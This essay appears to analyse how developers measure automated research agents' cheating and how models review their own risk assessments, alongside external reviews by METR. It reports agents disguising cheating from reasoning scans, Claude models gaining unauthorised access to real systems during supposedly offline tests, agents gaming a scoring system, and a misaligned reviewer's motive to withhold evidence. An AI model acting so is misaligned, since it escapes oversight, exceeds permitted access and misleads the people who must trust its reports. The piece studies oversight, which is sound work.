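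Recall probably also differs between kinds of cheating. Rerunning the same method leaves an obvious trace, while an agent that disguises a plan is trying to avoid leaving one. If the scan catches 90% of reruns and 20% of disguised plans, there were about 29 reruns and 40 disguised plans, so disguised plans, the more worrying kind, were more common.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the scan caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic adds that this may not hold for future models. The argument is reasonable, but it has a selection effect. A scan of the agents' reasoning will mostly find cheating that the reasoning reveals, so we can't use those cases to estimate how often agents cheat without writing it down.

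A different search at Anthropic illustrates the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. An AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and staff found that set only while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

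Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a sensible test of recall, but four cases are very few. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

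Planting known cases of cheating would give a much better estimate for the automated researchers. Suppose someone adds 50 records with known cheating to the honest ones and the scan catches 40. Its recall is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. If the agents' own cheating is as easy to find as the planted kind, the 39 confirmed cases imply between 44 and 58 in total. The test would need separate figures for each kind of cheating. It would also need some honest records that look odd, to measure false alarms.

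The hard part is making the planted cases realistic. An agent told to cheat may write about the instruction, and the scan could then succeed by detecting that text, as happened with the collusion detectors that Mohsin and Rahman tested. Some of the planted cheats should also leave no trace in the agent's reasoning. A few should be new tricks that aren't on the scan's list, since the April agents came up with tricks that nobody had listed.

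Meanwhile, people can concentrate on the results that matter. Spending a working day reading each of the 1,601 methods would take almost 13,000 hours. Reading only the ten winners would take 80 hours and cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers. This would make it less likely that a method that cheats ends up in use, though it wouldn't provide an estimate of how often agents cheat.

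### Models that review their own evaluation

Developers also use their models to assess the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, and includes Claude's review of that argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for the 24-minute review, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew.

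The reviewer, a Claude model, began by pointing out that it was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. First, one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that the reviewer considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, saying that with more time it would have addressed the first two in more detail.

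The leaked evaluations are the kind of flaw an AI auditor should find, because the evidence is in files it can search. What the review missed is unknown. Mythos 5 might overlook the same weaknesses in its own evaluation as the models and people who built that evaluation, and if it were misaligned, it would have a reason not to report the evidence.

Developers have an argument for trusting an assessment anyway. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that the model is unable to undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. The April agents, which ran on the same model, gamed a scoring system in ways its designers had not predicted. This doesn't refute the claim, because the agents did so openly enough for the researchers to notice. It does suggest testing the claim directly, by asking a model to distort an assessment and seeing whether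 the staff can tell. The argument from unreliability will also get weaker as models become more capable.

### METR's reading of the same evidence

METR externally reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

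How long the low rating will last depends on the reason for it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and a 10% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.5%. A reviewer puts the two at 30% and 2%, for a total of 0.6%. They agree that the risk is low. If the next model is so capable that both raise their second estimate to 50%, the developer's total becomes 2.5% and the reviewer's becomes 15%.

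Access to examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A human or AI critic with only the published report would have thought the monitoring was stronger.

This was a fairly light review, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and could not inspect the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it reviewed the text.

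METR had far more access for a second review in November, including extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

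These reviews can't be fairly compared with the one by Mythos 5, which listed specific problems in the record but still found the draft largely faithful. Mythos 5 had to say whether the draft matched what the company knew, which it could do even if the evidence was weak, while METR asked whether the evidence was good enough for the conclusion. Anthropic could give a model METR's question and the same files, and compare the objections before either reviewer sees the other's. The objections that only METR raised would be a first sample of what a Claude model misses when it reviews the case for its own safety.
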